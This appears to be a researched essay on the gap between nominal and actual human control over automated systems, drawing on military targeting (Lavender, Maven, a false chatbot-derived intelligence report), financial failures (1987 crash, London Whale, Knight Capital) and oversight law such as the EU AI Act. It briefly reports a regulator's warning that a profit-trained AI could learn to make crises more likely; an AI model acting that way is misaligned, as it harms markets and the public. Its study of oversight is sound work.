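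In 2016 a student F-16 pilot blacked out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft dived towards the ground faster than sound. The instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The aircraft's automatic recovery system pulled it up about 3,000 feet above the ground, as the student was regaining consciousness. An unconscious pilot has nominal control of the aircraft, with a working stick and the authority to use it, but no actual control.

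By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving about a dozen pilots. These claims are stronger than most counts of prevented accidents because flight recorders show where each aircraft was heading, though a few pilots might have recovered without help. Researchers who interviewed F-16 pilots found that trust grew as pilots heard about the saves and saw that the system rarely interfered. The Air Force has since added it to the F-35. At about one save a year, each year of delay may have led to roughly one death. Accident records attributed those deaths to pilot error rather than to a failure to delegate, which is one reason why too little delegation is hard to see in them.

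This decision was easier than most because the task is narrow, engineers can test the system against known terrain, and a needless pull-up usually does little harm. Choosing people to kill in a war has none of these advantages. The right to override may matter less than whether pilots understand how the automation behaves. Kahn and colleagues note that Airbus airliners have limits that pilots cannot exceed, while Boeing's let the pilot override them, and that both companies' aircraft have good safety records.

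### How closely officers checked Lavender's targets

In April 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported on Lavender, a system that Israel's army used in Gaza to rate how likely people were to be militants. The magazine's sources were six Israeli intelligence officers. Keating writes that the magazine found personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" early in the war, despite evidence that as many as 10 per cent of the system's identifications were wrong. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

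The army rejected this account. It said that it did not use AI to identify terrorists, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the magazine is right, officers had some actual control, but only over one sort of error. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and five of those 100 are women. Officers who check only a target's sex will stop at most five of the 100 errors. Senior commanders may not have had an illusion of control, though. According to +972, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found that about 90 per cent were correct and then authorised wide use of the list. On that account, the people who delegated knew roughly how often the system was wrong and decided that the errors were acceptable. Knowing what share of the errors officers caught would not have changed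 their minds, because the mistakes harmed other people.

If the army is right, its analysts had much more control, but we can't tell from their duty to examine every target how many wrong targets they caught. To settle the dispute, investigators would need to know how long officers spent on each case, what share of targets they rejected, and whether those were the wrong ones. No such records are public, and the experiment that gave Israeli personnel a replica targeting system can't replace them.

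### Maven and the school in Minab

The US military's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines intelligence and helps staff find and select targets. Military Times, citing the Washington Post, reported that it generated hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, which enabled American forces to hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

They also hit a school in the city of Minab that day, 28 February. Counts of the dead differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children killed, Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* (2026) reports 123 deaths, and Turse (2026) wrote in *Pentagon Report* in March that at least 175 people had died in what the military called a "targeting error".

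The most detailed account of what caused the attack on the Iranian primary school comes from US officials who spoke to the press in September. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reports, says that US intelligence had identified the site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent target information.

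If the officials are right, this expectation is a clear case of perceived control exceeding actual control, because staff thought they had a safeguard against stale intelligence that they did not have. Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If both the staff and the company were sincere, each thought that checking the age of the data was someone else's job. A final human approval would not have helped if the person approving the strike saw only the same outdated record. NORAD's officers had been able to ask the radar stations, but the planners here apparently did not consult the system that contained the correction.

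In a March article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who held humans responsible. This account overlaps with the previous one, since an outdated record could mislead planners using paper maps as easily as planners using Maven. To show that automation made the strike more likely, an inquiry would have to find that staff used to check recent images of each target and stopped because they trusted Maven, or that the pace left no time to check. The pace alone doesn't settle this, because the site had been on file for years and someone could have checked it long before the war began.

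The military's own inquiry could answer these questions, but the Pentagon has not published it. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that investigators began work in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Until the findings appear, the public has only leaks and Palantir's denial. Each source has a reason to blame someone else, since officials may prefer to fault the software or a colleague's missed note, and Palantir has contracts to protect.

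Keating reports that Palantir has since upgraded Maven to re-examine the underlying intelligence before making recommendations, and TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's new emphasis on protecting civilians. The upgrade may catch some outdated records. It will also give staff a better reason to expect Maven to catch them. If staff then check less themselves, the benefit will depend on whether Maven can access notes like the one from 2019.

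### A false report about a Chinese ship

During the same war, a false report of nuclear components on a Chinese ship nearly led American forces to board it. In this case, the error occurred at an earlier stage. The report circulated across the military in the spring and caused immediate alarm, according to CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

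CNN found that an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like conventional analysis. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

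Commanders who read such a report normally assume that a trained analyst has weighed the evidence. As an additional safeguard, they could cancel the operation, and in the end they did. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes passages of CNN's article saying that officials "dug deeper" into the report only just before the planned operation and discovered the chatbot's part in it. As at NORAD, they found the error by going back to the evidence behind the warning. NORAD's officers did so within minutes as routine, but it is unclear what prompted the check here. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor US Special Operations Command Pacific responded to its requests for comment.

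In the other cases, an institution had decided to give a machine some authority. In this case, an analyst chose to rely on a chatbot, and as far as the reporting shows, nobody in charge of the operation had made that decision. The finished report did not make the chatbot's use obvious. The commanders did not know AI had been used, so they could not judge how well people were overseeing it. CNN found that different parts of the military use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

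The episode became public because it almost led to a confrontation with China. A false report about a less important ship might have gone into a file without anyone noticing. To learn how often this happens, the military would have to require analysts to mark where they used AI, then check a random sample of the reports, including those that raised no alarm, against the original intelligence.

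## The record of automation in finance

Stock exchanges record every trade, unlike armed forces, which seldom write up the decisions that go well. Nearly all automated trades are uneventful. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) found that a change that made it easier for algorithms to trade on the New York Stock Exchange narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, especially for large companies. Investors who let a computer carry out their orders therefore usually save money. The famous failures are exceptions, though investigators have documented them unusually well, often to the minute.

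### Portfolio insurance

In the 1980s, many pension funds adopted a strategy called portfolio insurance, which was supposed to let them gain from rising share prices while limiting their losses when prices fell. A computer model set how much of the fund should be in shares at each level of the market, so the fund sold as prices fell and bought as they rose. Most of these funds traded index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because this was quicker and cheaper than trading hundreds of different shares. When prices fall, a fund that has sold futures makes a gain on them that roughly offsets its loss on shares of the same value.

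In a simple version of the rule, a fund has $100 million and never wants to have less than $80 million. It holds shares worth four times the amount by which its total exceeds $80 million, so it starts with $80 million in shares and $20 million in cash.

| Share prices | Value of fund | Shares allowed | Shares to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100.0m | $80.0m | – |
| Down 10% | $92.0m | $48.0m | $24.0m |
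| Down another 10% | $87.2m | $28.8m | $14.4m |
| Down another 10% | $84.3m | $17.3m | $8.6m |

Prices have now fallen by 27 per cent, but the fund has lost only 16 per cent. If prices had fallen that far before the fund could sell anything, it would have had $78.3 million, below its floor. The rule fails whenever prices drop by more than 25 per cent between sales, so the protection depends on other people continuing to buy.

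A single small fund could count on finding buyers when it needed to sell, but by October 1987 funds worth $60 billion to $90 billion were using portfolio insurance, according to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988). Chaired by Nicholas Brady, the task force investigated that month's crash for President Reagan. Under the typical model, a fund had to sell more than 20 per cent of its portfolio after a 10 per cent fall in the market. Prices fell by about that much between Wednesday 14 October and Friday 16 October, which required at least $12 billion of sales, but the portfolio insurers had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell 70 per cent of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could see that the insurers still had shares to sell, and some sold first in the hope of buying back at lower prices.

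On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones fell by 22.6 per cent and the main index future by 29 per cent. Portfolio insurers sold futures worth about $4 billion, and three of them also sold almost $2 billion of shares, but this was a small fraction of the amount their models calculated they should sell. The specialists, the dealers responsible for orderly trading on the New York exchange, had started the day with at most $3 billion to spend.

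The task force blamed an "illusion of liquidity". Each fund was right to think it could normally sell, but they could not all sell at once. No fund could have discovered this by testing its own system, because in a test the other funds would not have been selling. Pension funds with portfolio insurance also typically put more money into shares because they expected to get out quickly if prices fell, which is a clear case of risk compensation among professionals.

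Ordinary insurance comes from an insurer who has promised to pay. *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets* points out that many funds signed up for portfolio insurance, but nobody recruited offsetting sellers of insurance. After the crash, Robert Ferguson and John O'Brien proposed contracts in which other investors would commit in advance to buy futures at agreed prices if the market fell far enough. Those investors would presumably have charged for the risk, and the funds would have seen what their protection really cost.

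### How much of the crash portfolio insurance caused

The task force thought bad news had started the fall, mainly an unexpectedly large trade deficit and a proposed tax on takeovers. It argued that mechanical selling by portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds then turned the fall into a crash. *Preliminary Observations on the October 1987 Crash* (1988), from GAO, Congress's auditors, instead blamed a combination of economic, political, psychological and trading factors. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, also rejected any single cause, though they thought strategies using futures had made the fall faster and worse.

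Some of the task force's own figures give reason for doubt. Among the large institutions it tracked, mutual funds sold more shares in New York on Monday ($2.2 billion) than portfolio insurers did ($1.7 billion). London's market was also down 10 per cent by midday, before New York opened. However, a storm had closed London on Friday, so part of Monday's drop there was a delayed response to Friday's fall in New York.

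The amount insurers sold doesn't directly show how far they moved prices. Only 3 per cent of American shares changed hands while the market lost $1 trillion. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) estimated how much a sale of a given size should move prices, and their estimate for the 1987 crash is consistent with the actual fall. But in a 2013 draft they had predicted a fall only half as large as the real one, so the estimate seems to depend heavily on the details of the method. Albert Kyle had worked on the task force's staff.

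Whether or not the funds' selling contributed to the crash, they were mistaken to rely on being able to sell during one.

### Value-at-risk and the London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when companies' debts become riskier or safer. The press called the trader at the centre of the losses the London Whale because his positions were so large. People chose the trades, but an automated model estimated the risk for managers. In 2013 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described what happened when the bank replaced that model.

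Value-at-risk (VaR) is an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose on a bad day. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 95 per cent level is $100 million, its model predicts a larger loss on only one trading day in twenty. VaR does not show how much larger that loss could be, so a portfolio that loses $110 million on its bad days and one that loses $5 billion can have the same VaR.

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which held the trades, had a value-at-risk (VaR) limit of $95 million. In January 2012 it went over this limit and helped push the whole bank over a separate limit of $125 million. Managers temporarily raised both limits while they waited for a new model. The new model, which arrived at the end of January, cut the office's VaR for the same positions on 27 January from $132 million to $66 million.

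With VaR at $66 million under the new model, the office could have enlarged every position by 44 per cent without exceeding its limit. Under the old model, the VaR of that larger portfolio would have been $190 million, twice the limit. The portfolio roughly tripled in net size, from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March 2012. VaR need not triple when a portfolio does, because a model may treat some positions as offsetting others. The new model permitted the growth but did not cause all of it, since the traders had other reasons to buy, including a wish to offset old positions without selling them at a loss.

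The new model also contained mistakes. Staff copied data into its spreadsheets by hand, and the bank later found that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made prices look about half as volatile as they were. In May the bank went back to the old model and restated the office's average first-quarter VaR as $129 million instead of $67 million.

The managers had other warnings. From January to April the office breached its risk limits more than 330 times. At the end of February another of the bank's measures showed that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, which was close to the eventual loss, but a senior risk officer thought the numbers looked like garbage. JPMorgan's limits provided only nominal control, because exceeding one led to a message and a conversation, and traders could keep buying in the meantime.

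### Checking forecasts against losses

Regulators use backtesting to check banks' VaR models. A bank compares each day's forecast with the result and counts the exceptions, the days when it lost more than its VaR. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, introduced thresholds for the number of exceptions over 250 trading days, based on one-day VaR at the 99 per cent level. An accurate model should produce two or three.

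| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier for required capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.40 to 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 |

The Committee has since lowered the multipliers but kept the zones.

The test is good at exposing terrible models but often misses mediocre ones. An accurate model has about an 11 per cent chance of landing in the yellow or red zone by chance alone, while a model with twice as many exceptions as it should have will stay in the green zone 44 per cent of the time. The test is also slow. The London portfolio tripled in about 60 trading days, and a model that understated risk by that much would have produced only about one exception on average in that time.

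Backtesting also relies on honest results. By mid-March, the London traders were valuing their positions so generously that they hid about $432 million of losses, according to Senate investigators. On 10 April, they first reported a loss of $6 million for the day, then changed it to $400 million 90 minutes later. The revised loss was six times the average VaR the bank had reported for the office, but backtesting counts a loss above VaR as one exception, however large it is.

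A bank's total can also hide problems at one trading desk, so newer Basel rules require tests of each desk as well. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99 per cent level, or more than 30 at the 97.5 per cent level, can no longer use its own model to set its capital.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Managers at JPMorgan had months to react, while staff at the American broker Knight Capital had less than an hour. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how SMARS sent millions of unwanted orders on 1 August 2012. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

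The trouble began with Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left in SMARS. In 2005 programmers moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and nobody tested the function afterwards. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that used the same switch that had once turned on Power Peg, but a technician missed one of the eight SMARS servers. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

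At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system began sending staff emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders after customers already had their shares. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the customers' orders as complete but did not send that information to SMARS, so Power Peg did not stop.

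Senior staff noticed almost at once that large positions were building up in an account meant for temporary holdings, but the account mixed trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly trace them. Their main monitoring tool did not sound alarms or display the limits it was supposed to help enforce. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so some of its figures were wrong.

Knight left the problem mainly to its technology team, who looked for the cause while SMARS was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. This made Power Peg active on those servers too, and the flood of orders grew.

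Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders from SMARS. In that time, it made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Knight lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

Staff at Knight could see that something was wrong and had the power to disconnect SMARS, but they seem to have wanted an explanation before they acted. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. If staff had thought there was only a one in ten chance that a system was losing $10 million a minute, spending ten minutes looking for the cause would have had an expected cost of $10 million, probably far more than a short interruption in service. Nobody had done that calculation beforehand, and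 it is hard to do in the first minutes of a crisis.

Knight's executives believed they had adequate control. A review in 2011 had listed the firm's existing safeguards, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that Knight complied with the SEC's rules. It did not cover what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate saying that Knight had "processes" to comply, but believed that it certified the controls themselves. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not look more broadly at whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

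### Limits that block orders

The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010 and Knight broke, already required a better safeguard. Brokers must have automatic controls that block orders before they reach the market if the orders look like errors or duplicates, or would take the firm over a preset limit. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

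Knight had a $2 million limit on the temporary account, but it was not connected to anything that could stop an order. If the unwanted positions built up evenly, they passed $2 million in about a second. A limit that low might have interrupted normal business, but even a $100 million limit that blocked further orders would have stopped SMARS after about 40 seconds. If losses grew in proportion to the positions, Knight would then have lost around $7 million.

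A limit like this lets people decide in advance what they would otherwise have to decide in seconds. It still depends on their judgment, because a limit set too low will block good orders and one set too high won't help. People under pressure may also raise it, as JPMorgan did with its VaR limits. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but it had not applied the idea to SMARS.

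### Do trading halts calm markets?

Limits at one broker cannot stop a market fall in which thousands of investors each place a reasonable order. After the 1987 crash, the Presidential Task Force recommended "circuit breakers", such as price limits and coordinated trading halts. US share trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent, though neither pause applies late in the day. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market until the next day.

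A trading halt gives people time to find buyers, check their information and arrange credit. But investors who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts, which brings forward the fall it was meant to prevent. Economists call this the magnet effect.

There are signs of both in the 1987 crash. On Monday 19 October, the Dow lost the last 100 points of one steep fall after reports that the New York exchange might close. On Tuesday the futures exchange in Chicago suspended trading shortly after noon, and the Dow rose by 125 points in the next 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed, the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The task force thought the suspension had helped partly by cutting off most of the portfolio insurers. But the insurers' protection depended on being able to sell, and the suspension prevented that.

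A five-second trading pause seems to have stopped the fall in index futures during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Automatic selling had driven futures prices down steeply when the Chicago exchange's system paused trading. Prices then steadied and recovered. Many individual shares, which the pause did not cover, kept falling for several minutes, and some briefly traded for a cent.

China had a much worse experience in January 2016. Its new circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5 per cent and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7 per cent. It closed the market on 4 January, its first day in use, and again on 7 January, within half an hour of the opening. The second time, prices fell from the first threshold to the second within minutes of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the system that night. The thresholds were so close together that anyone who hadn't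 sold before the first halt had good reason to sell quickly after it.

American markets reached the 7 per cent threshold four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, but never reached 13 per cent while a second halt was still possible. A working group of exchanges and financial firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market, but its members had helped to design and run the system, and nobody can observe what prices would have done without it. In theory, some magnet effect is likely. In a model by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, prices become more volatile as they approach the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. The evidence is consistent with the view that halts can help if the thresholds are far apart and investors do not expect to be locked in.

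### Danielsson's illusion of control

In *The Illusion of Control* (2022), Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, argues that measuring risk can itself make the financial system more dangerous. He is writing about institutions and their regulators, whereas the London experiment measured the illusion of control in individual traders, using a chart they could not move.

Danielsson starts by distinguishing two kinds of risk. Exogenous risk comes from outside the system, as bad weather does for a farmer, and measuring it does not change it. Endogenous risk comes from how people in the system react to one another. Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin compared it to London's Millennium Bridge, which began to sway when it opened in 2000. Pedestrians adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which put them in time with each other and made the swaying worse.

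VaR models estimate risk mostly from recent price movements. After a few calm years their estimates are low, so banks that keep to a fixed VaR limit can take larger positions. If prices then become volatile, the estimates jump at many banks at once, and those banks all have to sell. On this view, the estimates are most reassuring while danger is building, and banks must cut risk when doing so does the most harm. Portfolio insurance had the same weakness, because each fund's rule made sense only if few others followed it.

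Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018) studied up to two centuries of data from 60 countries and found that unusually low volatility tended to come before banking crises, apparently because it encouraged people to borrow and lend more. The finding is a correlation, though, and other things, such as a long period of easy credit, can produce both calm markets and a lending boom.

Defenders of VaR think managers would be worse off without it. Philippe Jorion, who wrote a standard textbook on VaR, argued in the 1990s that even an imprecise measure gives managers a useful sense of how much risk they are running. Without one, they would have to rely on traders' own descriptions. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2002) found that VaR forecasts at six large American banks were generally too cautious, with losses exceeding them less often than expected. But the losses that did exceed the forecasts could be large,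 and many came close together during the market turmoil of 1998, the kind of period in which Danielsson would expect the models to fail.

The London Whale case partly supports each side. A lower VaR allowed the bank to take more risk, as Danielsson would predict. But the old VaR model and several other measures had correctly shown that the portfolio was dangerous, and managers overrode them. Without risk measures, managers would not have had those warnings. To show that measurement does more harm than good, Danielsson would need evidence that banks take less risk without it, which is hard to get because regulators require every large bank to measure its risk.

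Regulators have accepted part of the criticism. The newer Basel rules base capital requirements on expected shortfall, which is the average loss on the worst days, and calibrate it to a period of stress. Expected shortfall reflects the size of extreme losses, which VaR leaves out. But it is still estimated from past prices, and it can't show how many other banks will be selling at the same time.

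### AI agents in trading and credit

In a survey that the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published in late 2024, 75 per cent of financial firms were using AI. Just over half of the uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. Nearly half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because another company had supplied it. AI agents have become common since then, so the share of autonomous uses has probably risen.

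The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that traders using similar AI models might take similar positions and sell together in a crisis, much as the portfolio insurers did. It also warned that an AI system trained to make profits could learn that crises are profitable and act in ways that make them more likely. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board found that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring AI use, and pointed to firms' dependence on a few suppliers.

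Using similar AI models does not necessarily make traders follow the crowd. The Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee (2025) gave language models a trading task previously used to study herding in people. The models herded less than people had and relied more on their own information. They could be led to herd when instructions steered them towards maximising profit and herding was profitable. A trading firm might well give such instructions. In a real market, funds using the same model might also receive the same information, and then they could all sell without copying one another.

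Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that AI could shorten a crisis that once took days or weeks to minutes or hours, leaving central banks too little time to decide how to respond. They suggest that authorities develop their own AI systems and arrange some emergency lending in advance so that it starts automatically. Like a pre-trade limit, this automatic lending would follow a rule set in advance, and it could also trigger at the wrong time.

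In 2026 the Financial Stability Board preferred letting people set an agent's limits to having them approve its every step, which fits what happened at Knight. Knight's staff could not have approved 4 million trades one by one, but a limit connected to the order system could have stopped nearly all of them. Many banks may not be ready to enforce such limits, since American Banker has reported that 72 per cent lack kill switches and failure reporting for AI models. Knight's experience suggests that a bank with a kill switch also needs to decide in advance who should use it, and on what evidence.

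In credit, unlike in trading, mistakes can take years to appear. The Financial Policy Committee warned that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many lenders to misjudge the same risks. Suppose an AI system approves loans with a predicted default rate of 2 per cent and a true rate of 6 per cent, and most of the defaults come in the third year. A lender that waits for defaults to test the system will have made two more years of bad loans by then. Its staff may have had the power and the time to reject every one of them, but no sign that anything was wrong.

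## How laws and AI developers rely on human oversight

The lender in that example would comply with many of the world's rules on automated decisions, because its staff could have rejected any of the loans. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned American software that scores criminal defendants or families reported for child neglect. Green found them through news stories, academic articles and searches of recent legislation, so they are not a random sample.

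### What the policies ask of people

| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | Token human involvement can avoid the restriction |
| Insist on human discretion | 14 | People often overrule the algorithm in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | None of the documents defines "meaningful" precisely |

The best-known restriction is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. It gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions. European regulators have since advised that rubber-stamping does not count as human involvement. But some of this guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that reviewers aren't really deciding, which could encourage them to override correct decisions. If an algorithm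 is right in 95 of 100 cases and reviewers overrule it ten times to look independent, at least five of those overrides will be wrong.

Green argues that people can't do the job these policies give them. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overruled software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and so detained more people. The judges' record is harder to interpret, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Green also cites an exception, a study of child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their algorithm's errors. This evidence is reason to distrust untested oversight, but it doesn't show that oversight always fails.

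Green also argues that promising human oversight makes people accept tools they would otherwise reject. Detroit's police chief admitted that the force's facial recognition system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. After police arrested a man because of a false match, the chief blamed sloppy investigators. But even excellent oversight, catching 90 per cent of the false matches and accepting every true one, would have left most of the accepted matches wrong. Of every 100 matches, officers would still have acted on about ten false ones and four true ones.

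In a 2016 case, Wisconsin's supreme court relied on judges' discretion in the same way. It allowed judges to consult COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion over sentences. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the software. Green objects that there is no reason to use COMPAS if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the court needed to ask whether it was good enough to do so.

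### Evidence before adoption

Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would first have to show that the use is acceptable, that the algorithm is trustworthy, and that the decision does not depend too heavily on individual judgment. If people were to oversee the algorithm, the agency would also need evidence that they could do so. Researchers would test the oversight on members of the public, then on the officials who would use the algorithm. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the agency could adopt the algorithm, and the agency would keep monitoring it afterward. Green bases the proposal on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

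This would require an agency to estimate the catch rate instead of assuming it. The estimate might still be too high, since officials in a short trial may check more carefully than they would after a year of routine work. The procedure also takes time. Where Green's tests of trustworthiness and discretion conflict, the default is to leave the decision to people until research shows that the algorithm helps. That is cautious only if people decide reasonably well on their own, and the delay in fitting F-16s with automatic ground collision avoidance shows that waiting can lead to deaths.

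### Dignity, appeal and accountability

People may want human oversight even if it does not reduce errors. Participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment strongly favoured it, although their own adjustments made the results slightly worse. Green argues that government decisions often involve conflicting goals and unusual circumstances, which a fixed rule cannot weigh. Green also argues that people may find it dehumanising to have software judge them, and that due process requires that they can learn about a decision and challenge it. Clyde (2021) adds in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that people want decisions that others can justify to them in conversation.

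These are good reasons to give someone who loses a welfare payment a hearing with an official who can explain the decision and reverse it. They would be good reasons even if officials made as many mistakes as software. But an official who clicks through hundreds of cases without meeting anyone provides neither dignity nor an appeal. Clyde shares these values but concludes that human reviewers are a poor safeguard, because companies give them strict instructions and little power.

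Accountability is a weaker argument for human oversight. A named official gives the public someone to blame, but in Detroit the blame fell on investigators rather than on the people who chose the system. Green's procedure is meant to hold the agency's leaders accountable instead, by requiring the agency to justify its choice in public.

An appeal also has to come before the harm is permanent. It can restore a welfare payment, but it cannot help someone killed by a missile. The argument for overseeing irreversible decisions therefore depends much more on whether overseers stop errors in time.

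### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest conditions for permitted systems to those it classes as high-risk. These include systems used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings, as well as safety components of some regulated products. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that supply such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able to

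- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

This covers noticing an error and understanding it, as well as having the power to act, which are three of the four things that actual control requires. The list does not mention time, although a regulator could argue that oversight which always comes too late is not effective. It also does not mention whether overseers will be willing to use their powers, which they may not be if their employer penalises delays.

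The second item names automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that the provider only has to make it possible for overseers to stay aware of the bias and doesn't have to reduce it. Awareness may not help much, since Skitka's students underestimated their computer aid's reliability and still followed most of its wrong advice.

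Laux and Ruschemeier also think the Act should not place the duty to enable awareness of automation bias only on the provider, because the bias also depends on how an organisation uses the system. The hospital or welfare office that buys the system (a "deployer" in the Act) decides how many cases each person reviews. The Act requires deployers to choose competent overseers, but not specifically to address automation bias. A provider could therefore give a clear warning about the bias to an office that allows its staff only 20 seconds per case.

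The duty will also be hard to enforce. To prove that an official was biased in a particular case, a regulator would need to know what an unbiased official would have decided, and often nobody knows. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the task of defining clear standards for "effective" oversight as an unsolved challenge. Regulators could avoid judging individual cases by measuring how many planted errors a group of overseers catches, but Article 14 does not require such a test or set a minimum catch rate.

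Article 14 is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second check will add little if the same lookalikes fool both people. EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider two checks disproportionate, although a false match in these uses can lead to someone losing their freedom.

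These rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that postponed them came into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

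The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. The law presumes that a company that follows the official standards complies with the matching requirements, so the standards will largely determine what "effective" means in practice. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on automation bias. If the standard on oversight requires only a warning in the manual, companies will be able to comply without testing any overseers.

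### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09. It dates from 2012 and, as of March 2026, had last been revised in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, which put the deadline in early September, and a review every year after that. In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending.

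The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every attack. For a missile-defence gun, exercising that judgment could mean deciding when to switch it on.

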